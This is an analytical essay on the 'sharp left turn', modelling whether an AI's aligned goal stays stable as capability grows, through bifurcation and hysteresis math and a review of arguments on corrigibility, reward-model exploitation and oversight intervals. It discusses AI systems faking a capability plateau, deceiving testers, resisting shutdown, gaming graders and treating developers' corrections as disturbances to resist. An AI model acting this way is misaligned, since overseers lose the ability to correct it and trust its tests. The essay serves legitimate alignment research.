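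### When nobody sets it from outside

Developers choose the computing power, data and methods, and training then adjusts the weights, which determine both what the model can do and what it steers toward. According to Kaplan, the stage that teaches a model to write code also teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless. So during training, capability is part of the state, alongside the goal, rather than something developers set directly.

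Ignoring this can make an agent look safer than it is. Let x be the distance by which the effective goal has strayed from the intended one, and let it change at the rate (c − 1)x, so that the threshold is at c = 1. Hold c at 0.9, and a strayed goal returns from any distance. Now suppose that straying also raises capability, perhaps because the agent starts to pick training material that serves its new goal:

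dx/dt = (c − 1) x

dc/dt = x²

Suppose capability again starts at c = 0.9. If the goal is displaced by 0.05, it returns, and capability settles at about 0.913. If it is displaced by 0.15, capability passes 1 before the goal can return, and the goal then moves away permanently. The cutoff between these outcomes is a displacement of 0.1, exactly the initial distance between c and its threshold of 1. A tester who held capability fixed at 0.9 would not have found this cutoff.

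Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes two real loops that could work like this. AIs could contribute to AI capabilities research or seek out their own new training data. He considers the second riskier, because a model's values come more from its data than from its architecture, but he thinks the risks are manageable.

A modeler can avoid the problem by using c for something developers fix before training, such as the number of parameters under an unchanged training recipe. Capability is then one of the results of training. Pan and colleagues made this choice when they varied the size of their networks. It works best for a series of separately trained models. It works less well if each model helps build the next, because if one model's goal strayed, that could affect the next model's capability.

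### A true step and a steep slope

The sharp left turn sounds like a claim that capability jumps. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit (2022) distinguishes a true step, where a quantity skips the values in between, from a slope steep enough to look like a step from a distance. He thinks many disagreements about AI safety depend on which of the two people expect. Those who expect a step sort systems into two kinds, such as weak ones that can neither kill us nor help with alignment and strong ones that can do both. On this view, lessons about weak systems don't carry over to strong ones.

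On a slope there are intermediate systems, such as some that reason generally but within tight bounds and some that try to deceive people but do it badly. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a large model on tasks designed to reveal deception. If the slope is continuous, the model cannot go from hopeless at deception to lethally good at it in one training step, so the developers catch a clumsy deceiver and can experiment on it. They probably get more than one attempt at alignment, and they may be able to use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one. He doesn't claim that this solves alignment, because people could align every system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

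One commenter asked whether the distinction matters in practice if a system could improve continuously from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. A reply defending the post gave two reasons why it does. A system that learns so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the world around it would already look different. Developers who control the training can also slow or stop it if their oversight is fast enough.

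The commenter then proposed a case with no predecessors, in which somebody thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and the first run takes a day to reach preschool level and another day to reach superintelligence. The reply was that somebody would still have to choose to continue past human level, and that an earlier, smaller disaster might already have led people to put oversight in place. The commenter actually expected the transition to take a year or two, which would be too little time to solve hard problems, and expected competition to rule out a pause. Another participant warned that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at human level while it continued to improve.

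I think the reply is right that a slope helps developers in a way a step does not, and the commenter is right that it helps only if they react faster than the system improves. A faked plateau would make matters worse, because developers would underestimate c.

Continuity in c guarantees agents of intermediate capability, including clumsy deceivers if clumsiness is a lack of skill, but if there is a bifurcation, it does not guarantee agents with intermediate goals. According to another comment on the post, the long-run outcome of a completely continuous system can change discontinuously with a parameter. An agent just below the threshold may return to exactly the intended goal, however long developers watch it.

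### Smooth on one axis, abrupt on another

Kulveit notes that some capabilities of language models jump during training, and suggests distinguishing continuity in real time from continuity in learning time. The progress from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two game-playing systems, looks much less like a jump when plotted against learning effort.

OpenAI's loss figures raise the same issue. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures for 13 models released since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

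Suppose the aligned attractor loses stability when loss has fallen another 0.05. The threshold stays at the same loss whatever the rate of progress, but developers would reach it in about two years and three months at the old rate and in less than four months at the new one.

The bend appears in a plot against calendar time, and Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training computation instead. The curve might look smoother on that axis. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and within months benefited from two years of research and unused computing power. If so, progress per unit of computation could have been fairly steady throughout. The bend may also come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it does, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity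 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports, although the blog itself doubts this. Newer models may look better because developers train them more heavily on code, which is what OpenAI tests on. Ivanov's results hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which makes that explanation less likely, at least for open models.

The capability curve also depends on whose models it includes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A curve through the industry's best models follows first one company and then the other. The goals belong to particular training processes, so c should follow one developer's models at a time.

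### Smooth by one measure, abrupt by another

The choice of vertical axis matters just as much. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere described emergent abilities of language models, which are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in response, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the scoring method often creates the jump.

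Their argument is easy to see with a ten-token answer that counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.8 | 11 percent |
| 0.9 | 35 percent |
| 0.99 | 90 percent |

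The left column improves steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

Some jumps are still real. People often need the whole answer to be correct, as with a bank account number. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found that models performed at chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even when the researchers scored them on a continuous scale.

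The same problem affects newer measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes with 50% success. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A steady gain in ability would look like a leap as a model passed through that range. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The fourth, which allows a model no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed a linear trend. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no break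 where OpenAI's loss curve bends. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, which loss does not measure.

A bifurcation is less sensitive to the choice of capability measure than a jump in scores is. In the earlier learning example, complying became unstable at c = 4. If we measure capability by the square root of c instead, the threshold moves to 2, and the eigenvalue still passes through zero there. Any smooth relabeling that keeps agents in the same order, and whose slope is never zero, can move the threshold but can't remove it. Relabeling can still make a forecast wrong, though. The eigenvalue in that example, 0.5c − 2, is linear in c but not in its square root, so extending a straight line from early readings would predict the threshold correctly only if capability were measured by c.

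### Whether to expect a leap at all

The analogy with evolution suggests that capability may jump suddenly, as it did when humans pulled ahead of other apes. Pope argues that this jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture then let people pass on some of what they learned. If even a ten-thousandth of it survived, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. On this account, brains improved smoothly throughout, and capability jumped because people became able to pass on what they learned.

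AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. They do not discard billions of steps of learning for each one they keep, so Pope sees no similar untapped reserve. He expects that loops in which AIs improve AI could still make progress fast, but less abruptly than culture did.

This seems to me a strong argument against a leap on the human scale, but a weaker one against smaller leaps. If gw is right about OpenAI, a company delayed for two years could release its own modest reserve within months. Byrnes's reply to Pope, about AIs that judge and build on their own ideas, doesn't depend on a reserve.

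But the best reply is that the sharp left turn requires only that alignment fail to follow capability, not that capability leap. Pope answers this by listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects that none of the advances would ruin any of the techniques, except techniques that rely on a model's internal structure. He also proposes testing a randomly chosen technique and advance together. That experiment would be useful, but a good result would be limited evidence against the bifurcation model, which also predicts that the techniques keep working below a threshold.

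### Slow compared with the goal

The 24-hour exchange compared how fast capability grows with how fast developers act. For the equation, the relevant comparison is between how fast capability grows and how fast a disturbed goal returns to equilibrium. If the goal returns quickly relative to capability growth, it stays near the equilibrium for the current value of c, and we can meaningfully ask at which c that equilibrium becomes unstable.

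This condition always fails close to the threshold. The rod took 10 units of time to lose most of a small tilt at a load of 0.9, and 100 units at 0.99. If each training run lasts 50 units, less than 1 percent of a disturbance remains at the end of a run at 0.9, but about 61 percent remains at 0.99. A model at 0.99 would therefore keep most of whatever goal it started with, even though the intended goal is still an attractor.

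A rising parameter can also hide a threshold that the system has already passed. Let the load rise steadily from 0.9 by 0.001 per unit of time. A small tilt shrinks until the load reaches 1, by which point it is about 1/150 of its original size. Then it starts to grow, but from so low a level that at a load of 1.05 it is still only about 1/40 of what it was, and it regains its original size only at 1.1. A tester at 1.05 would see a rod closer to upright than at the start. If the developers stopped raising the load there, the tilt would still be back to its original size after another 75 units of time. So the power to halt training, on which the reply to the 24-hour scenario relied, may not help once capability has passed the threshold. (Random disturbances would make the tilt show sooner.)

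Fast change can cause a failure without any threshold in c. Suppose new abilities keep opening up new choices, so that the aligned attractor moves, and the restoring force can move the goal by at most 1 unit a month. If the attractor moves by 0.2 units a month, the goal follows a little way behind. If progress becomes seven times as fast, the attractor moves by 1.4 units a month and the goal falls steadily behind, possibly into another basin. Developers could have gone through the same values of c safely at the lower speed. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. Slowing down prevents it, but does not prevent the failure that comes from passing a true bifurcation.

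### The continuity that the model needs

The bifurcation model requires the forces on the goal to vary smoothly with capability, so that a small increase in c only slightly changes how a strayed goal moves. If a developer instead replaces the whole training method between two AI models and the new one turns out misaligned, the replacement is enough to explain the misalignment, and measurements from the old method would not have revealed a threshold.

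It also requires the goal to settle faster than c changes, at least until c gets close to the threshold. Capability can still increase quickly from month to month, as long as each training run lasts long enough for the goal to settle. Not every benchmark has to rise smoothly, and there don't have to be intermediate goals between the aligned goal and the one that replaces it.

Capability doesn't have to pass through every value, and in practice it doesn't, because developers train separate models and c moves in steps between them. The size of the steps affects only what people can learn beforehand. On the rod's scale, models at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would take 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 units of time to recover from a disturbance, which would be a clear warning. A developer who went straight from 0.6 to 1.1 would get only the first of those readings before having a misaligned model. At four models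 a year, the faster fall in OpenAI's loss means steps of about 0.04, compared with less than 0.006 before.

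## Finding what holds the aligned goal in place

An aligned goal can lose stability only if it starts as an attractor, which requires a restoring force like the spring in the rod's hinge. Writers on the sharp left turn disagree about whether such a force exists, where it would come from, and whether capability strengthens or weakens it.

### A well with a free parameter

In Soares's picture, capabilities have an attractor well, but the goal is a free parameter within it. He sees no comparable well that pulls the goal toward what developers want.

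*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, explains the difference with two flaws that a model might pick up in training. One is a bad rule of thumb, that the answer to a problem with logarithms nearly always starts with the digit 2. When the model eventually relies on this rule to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation comes out wrong, and the model traces the error to the rule and stops trusting it. The other flaw is a desire to make people psychologically dependent on the model, which it picked up because graders rewarded flattery. The model may notice this desire too, but what it does about it depends on its other desires at the time. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness that came with it, or blend them into some new trait, and there is no error like the one in the simulation to show which of these is right.

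A goal like this resembles a ball on a level table, which stays wherever a push leaves it. The direction of the push is neutral, meaning that nothing moves a displaced system back or pushes it further.

Let x be the distance of the effective goal from the intended one, positive on one side and negative on the other. Suppose that small random disturbances of strength D act on it at every step, from mislabeled data, bugs and the like. With no restoring force, x takes a random walk. Over many runs, its spread (the standard deviation) after t steps is

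√(2Dt)

With D = 0.01, the spread is 0.14 after one step and about 1.4 after 100, and it grows without limit. If a restoring force removes a fraction r of the distance per unit of time, the spread becomes √((D/r)(1 − e^(−2rt))), which levels off at √(D/r). A negative r represents a force that pushes a strayed goal further away.

| Steps | Strong return (r = 0.1) | Weak return (r = 0.01) | No force (r = 0) | Push away (r = −0.01) |
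|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 2.53 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 55 |

In a bifurcation, rising capability would move the agent from the left of this table to the right. In the free-parameter picture, the agent is in the "no force" column at every level of capability. The eigenvalue is zero both before and after the turn, so it has no threshold to cross.

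Alignment could still hold for a long time and then fail. A goal that is 0.7 away from the intended one may do no visible harm in an agent that only answers questions, but a great deal of harm in one that runs a company. Greater capability would then increase the harm from a drift that had been going on all along. The table also shows that a weak spring, no spring and a weak push would be hard to tell apart early, because after 25 steps they have produced almost the same spread.

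The drift is worse with more than one neutral direction. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the choice of a goal has unbounded degrees of freedom. With 100 independent neutral directions, the typical distance from the intended goal after 100 steps would be about 14.

But Soares describes more than pure drift. He compares a trained habit of accepting shutdown to an early mistake in arithmetic that the later development of arithmetic sweeps away. The incentive to survive actively pushes against the habit, and it gets stronger as the agent gets better at pursuing goals. In one place he denies only that alignment has an "analogously-strong" well, which leaves room for a weak one. A weak spring created by training, working against a load that grows with capability, would be exactly the rod model. But he gives no reason to think that the habit would return after a disturbance at low capability,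 and a habit that nothing has pushed against yet may look as steady as a stable one.

The spring could also have the wrong resting position. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, training does act on goals, but it favors whichever goal scores best, which is rarely exactly the one developers intended. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its reasoning on whether its math exercises help anyone. It would score worse than an AI with some odder goal that leaves it content to do ten million calculus problems in a row. Suppose this selection steadily pushes the goal away from the intended one by 0.02 per step. With a return rate of 0.1, the goal settles 0.2 away, which may be close enough. With no restoring force, it is 2 away after 100 steps and still moving.

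### The corrigibility basin

The best-known argument for a restoring force, Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), predates Soares's post. Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would pass from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about some of them, but it only has to know that the overseer wants its understanding to improve. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, and he compares developing AI to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

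Suppose each generation adds an error of 0.1, always in the same direction. If agents pass on their errors unchanged, the tenth generation is off by 1. If each generation also removes half of the error it inherits, the total settles at 0.2.

This only works if the agent cooperates for the right reason. An agent might share its overseer's long-term values and cooperate because doing so serves those values. Christiano points out that a slight difference in values would then make the two adversaries, since the agent would have a reason to resist correction. His corrigible agent accepts shutdown simply because the overseer wants it to shut down now. It doesn't need an accurate theory of human values to predict that people dislike lies and want the off switch to work. More capable agents should predict such things better, so on this account the restoring force grows with capability.

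A basin's width is different from the strength of the pull inside it, however. Christiano argues mainly for width, which protects against large disturbances. A bifurcation like the rod's depends on the pull near the bottom, and a wide basin can still be nearly flat there.

Christiano also grants that some small changes to a mind would knock it off course, and he hopes we can design agents for which such changes are unlikely. He sets aside whether the agent's predictions hold up in situations unlike its training, and suggests adversarial training (training on cases chosen to make the system fail) for that problem. This is a large omission, because the sharp left turn is about precisely those situations. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle when it is more intelligent and do something extreme. Christiano replies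 that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle that it reconsiders.

Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, gives people a larger role in holding the goal in place. He proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, arguing that almost every other useful goal leads an agent to protect itself from change. An almost corrigible AI would help its creators modify it, and they would gradually make it fully corrigible. The developers would then supply much of the restoring force, but the AI would have to cooperate with their changes.

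*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that developers can only correct what they can detect. Suppose someone has to build a cargo ship for the open ocean but can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up at once, and the builder fixes them. The lake can't reproduce ten years of salt and wear followed by a storm, so the builder has to calculate those stresses from theory. According to the essay, nobody has such a theory for AI. Worse, the easiest way to remove a bad behavior is to train against examples of it, which may only teach the model to pass the test without removing the cause.

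Suppose the goal in the model can stray in two directions, and tests reveal only one of them. Developers might hold the visible error at 0.32 indefinitely, so that every test suggests a stable attractor, while the hidden error reaches 1.41 after 100 steps.

In one of the essay's examples, the force holding the goal in place weakens. A person may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say. If the person grows cleverer and the imagined mentor doesn't, the person can out-argue the mentor more and more easily. An AI that stays aligned by consulting a fixed model of its overseer would have the same problem.

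According to the essay, each flaw the developers fix improves the odds a little, but the gains should run out quickly, and the approach is nearly guaranteed to fail. That estimate comes from listing ways a hypothetical design could pass every test and fail later, a method the essay acknowledges may overstate the risk. The argument shows that there can be directions with no restoring force, but it gives much weaker grounds for near certainty that one of them will be disastrous. Harms has since conceded that the picture of a basin hides a critical difficulty.

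### Agents that guard the goals they have

An agent might also hold its own goal in place. The plan to let a model preserve its good goals through the sharp left turn depends on this. A model with a goal has a reason to pass that goal on to its later versions, because they will then act on it.

Thane Ruthenis, in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, takes this furthest. He agrees that the turn would break many alignment techniques, including everything based on human feedback, but he argues that a sufficiently safe goal instilled beforehand would persist forever. In his reading of the analogy with evolution, human values survived the human version of the turn, though genetic fitness did not, and people now try to protect those values against future change. He even thinks the turn is good news, because without it training could go on changing the AI's goal at every level of intelligence,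 and developers would have to keep correcting it.

An agent can guard its goal without returning it to the intended one. If a vigilant agent blocks most disturbances, so that D falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the spread after 100 steps is 0.14 instead of 1.4. Like rust in the rod's hinge, this vigilance slows the drift but provides no restoring force. A more careful agent might keep a record of its goal and undo any departure from it. That would be a true restoring force, but it would lead back to the recorded goal. If that goal was 0.5 away from the intended one, the agent will return to 0.5 after every disturbance, and it will treat the developers' attempts to fix the error as disturbances too.

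For the plan to work, then, the AI must have a good goal first and gain the ability to guard it soon after. The plan's defenders expect an AI to be able to reflect on its goals before it can plan well in general. Many people who aren't especially good at planning can still see that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. If both abilities arrived together during the turn, the AI would have no time to prepare. It might also fail to notice subtle changes in itself. Ruthenis expects an AI at this stage to be about as flawed as people are, so it could misread its own goal and make the mistake permanent.

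People disagree about how well human values have persisted. One commenter on Ruthenis's post notes that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would have run the galaxy abominably by modern standards. The commenter argues that anyone who cites love and laughter as the values that lasted is choosing them after seeing which ones did. Others reply that much of the difference lies in strategies for reaching shared ends such as safety and prosperity, or that people of the past would agree with us after enough reflection. Ruthenis later gave up part of his claim because he came to doubt that even two people alive today would reach the same values after such reflection.

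The values that lasted may have done so because they kept being rewarded, rather than because anyone guarded them. People who cared about relationships and social status may have kept doing better than those who did not, both before and after the invention of writing. Those rewards would be an external restoring force, and an AI would have one only if something in its environment kept rewarding the right goal.

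### Knowing what is good and acting on it

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim. He starts from a passing remark in a technical paper on training language models from feedback. Such training often uses a reward model to score the answers that a policy produces, and the remark was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy.

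Millidge thinks there are general reasons for this. Judging whether a situation would be good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they can get it. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small component on top of a large language model, which suggests that the large model has already learned most of what judging requires. Uncertainty also does less harm in judging than in acting. An AI that can't tell whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and lose little, but an AI that has to act in an uncertain world has no such easy rule.

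If Millidge is right, a capable agent could recognize that its goal had strayed before it could do much damage. But recognizing the change would not correct it unless the agent's judgment governed what it does or what its developers reward. Millidge calls what is needed "homeostatic value systems", and says he does not completely understand how to instill values in the kind of agent he has in mind.

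He also notes that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find and exploit its mistakes, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, as it usually is. So it matters which improves faster. Suppose that as capability grows, the pull from the judge rises from 1 to 2, while the push from exploiting the judge's mistakes rises from 0.5 to 3. The net force starts at 0.5 toward the intended goal and ends at 1 away from it, so it reverses at some threshold in between, even though the judge's pull doubled.

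### How capability could remove the force

A review of Soares's post on LessWrong, the forum where he published it, proposes that training itself could stop holding the old goal in place. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together pursue some goal fairly well. The gradient, which is the change in the network's weights that would most improve its score, points toward greater capability and so toward a more coherent agent, but not toward a coherent agent with the old goals. The new agent would store its goals in a different way, and agents with many different goals could score better than the old collection did. The reviewer has not worked on the problem and does not claim to understand it well, so this is best read as an intuition about training.

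The transition could happen gradually, as the components that are best at pursuing goals take over more of the network. That would resemble Mohseni's population of AI variants. It could also be a switch from the loose collection to a coherent agent. In that case, a different system would replace the one that had the old goal, rather than the same system's goal being pushed out of its basin.

The old goal most likely stayed in place before because straying from it lowered the agent's reward. A weak agent that stops caring about its users will give careless answers and lose reward. But a strong agent can work out what the graders want and supply it, whatever its own reasons are, so training no longer penalizes the change of goal.

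Suppose the restoring force is 1/c. It falls from 1 at c = 1 to 0.1 at c = 10 and 0.01 at c = 100 but never reaches zero, so the goal only approaches being neutral. To get a bifurcation, the modeler has to add a push in the other direction, such as the incentive to avoid shutdown. If that push is 0.05, the aligned attractor loses stability at c = 20.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe a different danger, from the agent's own planning. An agent with a long task keeps a stack of aims. It might want to do what its developers ask, and therefore to build a website, and therefore to repair a particular function. When the repair isn't working, a good planner steps back to the website and looks for another way to build it. Ideally, the agent steps back exactly when replanning from some higher level, with everything it now knows, would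 change what it does next. Stepping back too early or too late wastes effort, either on remaking the same plan or on continuing one the agent will drop.

This rule applies to the higher levels too. Suppose the agent would abandon "do what the developers ask" if it thought the matter through. Thinking it through would then change what the agent does next, so an agent following the rule would do so. An agent whose alignment depends on leaving some question unexamined will lose that alignment as it becomes a better planner. Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to follow the rule exactly, but they expect more capable agents to follow it more closely.

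The aligned goal is held here more as if by a latch than by a spring. It stays in place until the agent examines it, and then it is lost all at once. If the chance of an examination is 0.1 percent per task, the goal has a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 tasks. At 1 percent per task it has a 37 percent chance, and at 5 percent less than 1 percent. The chance of survival falls steeply, but the goal does not pass from stable to unstable at any value of c. The goal also would not recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before it is lost, so the push-and-release test would give no warning.

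Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of both ingredients in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They gave the models quadratic equations that do not factor neatly, told them to start by factoring, and interrupted at intervals to ask whether it was time to change methods. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as the rule would predict, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. However, the answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers chose the wording arbitrarily.

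The researchers also asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and searched the answers for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. GPT-4 may have had less left to revise, or it may have been more willing to revise whatever it examined. A third experiment, a simple gambling task in which the models had to find the best of three levers, showed no obvious trend with capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and preferences among cards are very different from a commitment to human oversight.

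People are a partial counterexample. They step back from failed methods dozens of times a day, yet are known for pursuing pointless projects for years without asking why. So an agent can plan well enough to be very useful and still seldom examine its highest aims. We don't know whether this would hold well above the human level.

### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether people are still overseeing the AI. The optimists picture an AI that works closely with people, who can tell it what they think of each new option it discovers. People can also give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, just as Byrnes opposes making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. The pessimists picture an AI that makes discoveries, tests them and builds on them by itself for a long time. Such an AI can learn from experiments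 which of its ideas are true, but not which of its new options are good.

To show what can happen without supervision, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who gives humans their drives. She checks that these lead to high genetic fitness in Africa 100,000 years ago, then leaves until today. She returns to find people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Humans have changed their surroundings so much that the drives now lead to something other than high genetic fitness, and Ev was not there to correct anything.

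AI developers could stay closely involved, but Byrnes doubts that they will, because he expects people to build AIs that no longer need human involvement at each step. He thinks it is an open question whether an AI's good motives would survive such autonomy, "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he leans toward pessimism overall.

Greater autonomy can produce a threshold even if capability stays the same. Suppose an agent's goal has strayed from the aligned goal, and the error, meaning the distance between them, grows by 1 percent with each step of unsupervised learning. Suppose also that each human review halves the error. With a review every 50 steps, the error grows by 64 percent between reviews and then halves, so it shrinks over time. With a review every 100 steps, it grows by a factor of 2.7 before it halves, so it keeps growing overall. The aligned attractor becomes unstable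 when the interval between reviews exceeds about 70 steps.

Developers who let more capable models work longer between reviews would cross this threshold as c rose, and capability would look like the cause. They could get back across it by reviewing more often, but this has limits if capability also makes mistakes harder to find. If each review removes only 20 percent of the error, the longest safe interval between reviews falls from about 70 steps to 22.

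### Four cases

The positions sort into four cases according to what happens to the restoring force as capability grows.

| Case | Restoring force on a strayed goal | Closest arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned attractor | Absent at every level of capability | Soares's free parameter |
| Weakening attractor | Present at first, then shrinking | The gradient argument, if something also pushes the goal away; Byrnes's concern, if autonomy grows with capability |
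| Persistent attractor | Present throughout | Ruthenis |
| Deepening attractor | Growing | Christiano; Millidge, if good judgment governs action |

Only the weakening attractor fits the bifurcation hypothesis, and only if the restoring force falls to zero. A force that drops from 1 to 0.2 and levels off makes recovery five times slower but produces no threshold. The stepping-back argument is hard to fit into this scheme, because a latch can open without any weakening of the restoring force.

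The persistent and deepening cases are not necessarily safe. A large enough disturbance can still push the goal out of its basin, and an unchanged goal can lead a more capable agent to worse actions. Nearly all of these arguments rest on analogy and intuition, so choosing between them will depend in large part on experiments on how alignment training generalizes.

One agent may also belong to several cases at once. Its understanding of what people want could improve with capability while its habit of accepting shutdown weakens and some untested preference drifts freely. A modeler who averages these would find a moderately stable goal and miss the part that is about to become unstable.

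## Writing the equation and seeing whether it jumps

If the restoring force falls to zero, the aligned attractor loses its stability. The goal might then move away gradually as capability rises, or it might jump a long way at once. Which happens depends on the forces that act on the goal once it is some distance from the attractor, so the modeler needs an equation that still holds there.

As before, x is the distance between the effective goal and the intended one. Let m be the destabilizing pressure on the goal minus the restoring force, each per unit of distance. In the earlier example, the pressure is 0.05 and the restoring force is 1/c, so m = 0.05 − 1/c, which rises smoothly with capability c and passes zero at c = 20.

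Two equations with the same m can behave very differently. The two below are illustrations, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured these numbers in an AI system.

### A goal that drifts away

In the smooth case, the goal changes at the rate

dx/dt = mx + 0.1 − x³

The 0.1 is a small constant push in one direction, like the one training would exert if the best-scoring goal differed slightly from the intended one. The last term pulls the goal back, negligibly when the error is small (0.001 at x = 0.1) and strongly when it is large (1 at x = 1).

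The goal settles where the right-hand side is zero. At m = −1, x is about 0.10. At m = 0 the first term vanishes, which leaves x³ = 0.1, so x is about 0.46. At m = 1, x is about 1.05. The goal doesn't jump anywhere in between, and raising m by 0.1 never moves it by more than about 0.07.

So nothing special happens at m = 0, even though the pressure overtakes the restoring force there. The equilibrium stays stable throughout. Recovery from a small disturbance slows at first, taking about twice as long near m = −0.26 as at m = −1, and then speeds up again.

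This equation does have a bifurcation, but it doesn't affect the attractor the agent's goal is following. When m passes 0.41, a second attractor appears at about x = −0.37, on the other side of the intended goal. By then the agent's goal is at 0.74, and it keeps following its original attractor unless a large disturbance pushes it to the new one. A modeler who finds a bifurcation therefore still has to check that it affects the attractor the agent is at.

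Without the constant push, the intended goal would lose its stability at m = 0, but there would still be no jump. Two new attractors would start at zero and move apart as m grew, each at a distance of √m from zero, so at m = 0.01 the goal would rest 0.1 from zero. The rod behaves the same way past its threshold.

### A goal that jumps and stays away

In the jump case, the equation is

dx/dt = mx + x³ − x⁵

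The cubic term has changed sign, so it now pushes a strayed goal further away. At larger distances, the last term outweighs it and stops the drift. The equation has no constant term, so the intended goal, x = 0, is an equilibrium at every level of capability.

That equilibrium is an attractor as long as m is below zero. Once m passes zero, even the smallest error grows until x is about 1, where the last two terms cancel. An arbitrarily small change in m therefore makes the goal's stable value jump from 0 to about 1.

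Lowering m a little does not bring the goal back. At m = −0.1 the intended goal is an attractor again, but the agent's goal is still at rest far away, at 0.94. Apart from zero, the equilibria lie where

x² = (1 ± √(1 + 4m)) / 2

and the square root has no real value once m is below −0.25. Only then does the distant attractor disappear, and the goal returns to zero. This is hysteresis, the property that undoing a change requires moving the parameter back past the value at which the change occurred.

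| m | Smooth case | Jump case, m rising | Jump case, m falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

If m is again 0.05 − 1/c, the agent loses its aligned goal at c = 20 and regains it only when c falls below 3.3. Developers who noticed the failure and went back to c = 19 would not restore the aligned goal.

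They could also keep m fixed and retrain the goal. At m = −0.1 the boundary between the two basins is at 0.34, so if training moved the goal from 0.94 to below 0.34, the goal would return the rest of the way on its own. This doesn't work above m = 0, because the intended goal no longer has a basin.

Hysteresis matters only if the strayed goal carries over. It does if developers keep training the same model, and it may if they let the model write training data for its successor. Reloading a copy saved before the failure restores the old goal along with the old capability. A new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the strayed goal either, although it could still end up at the distant attractor if its training starts in that attractor's basin.

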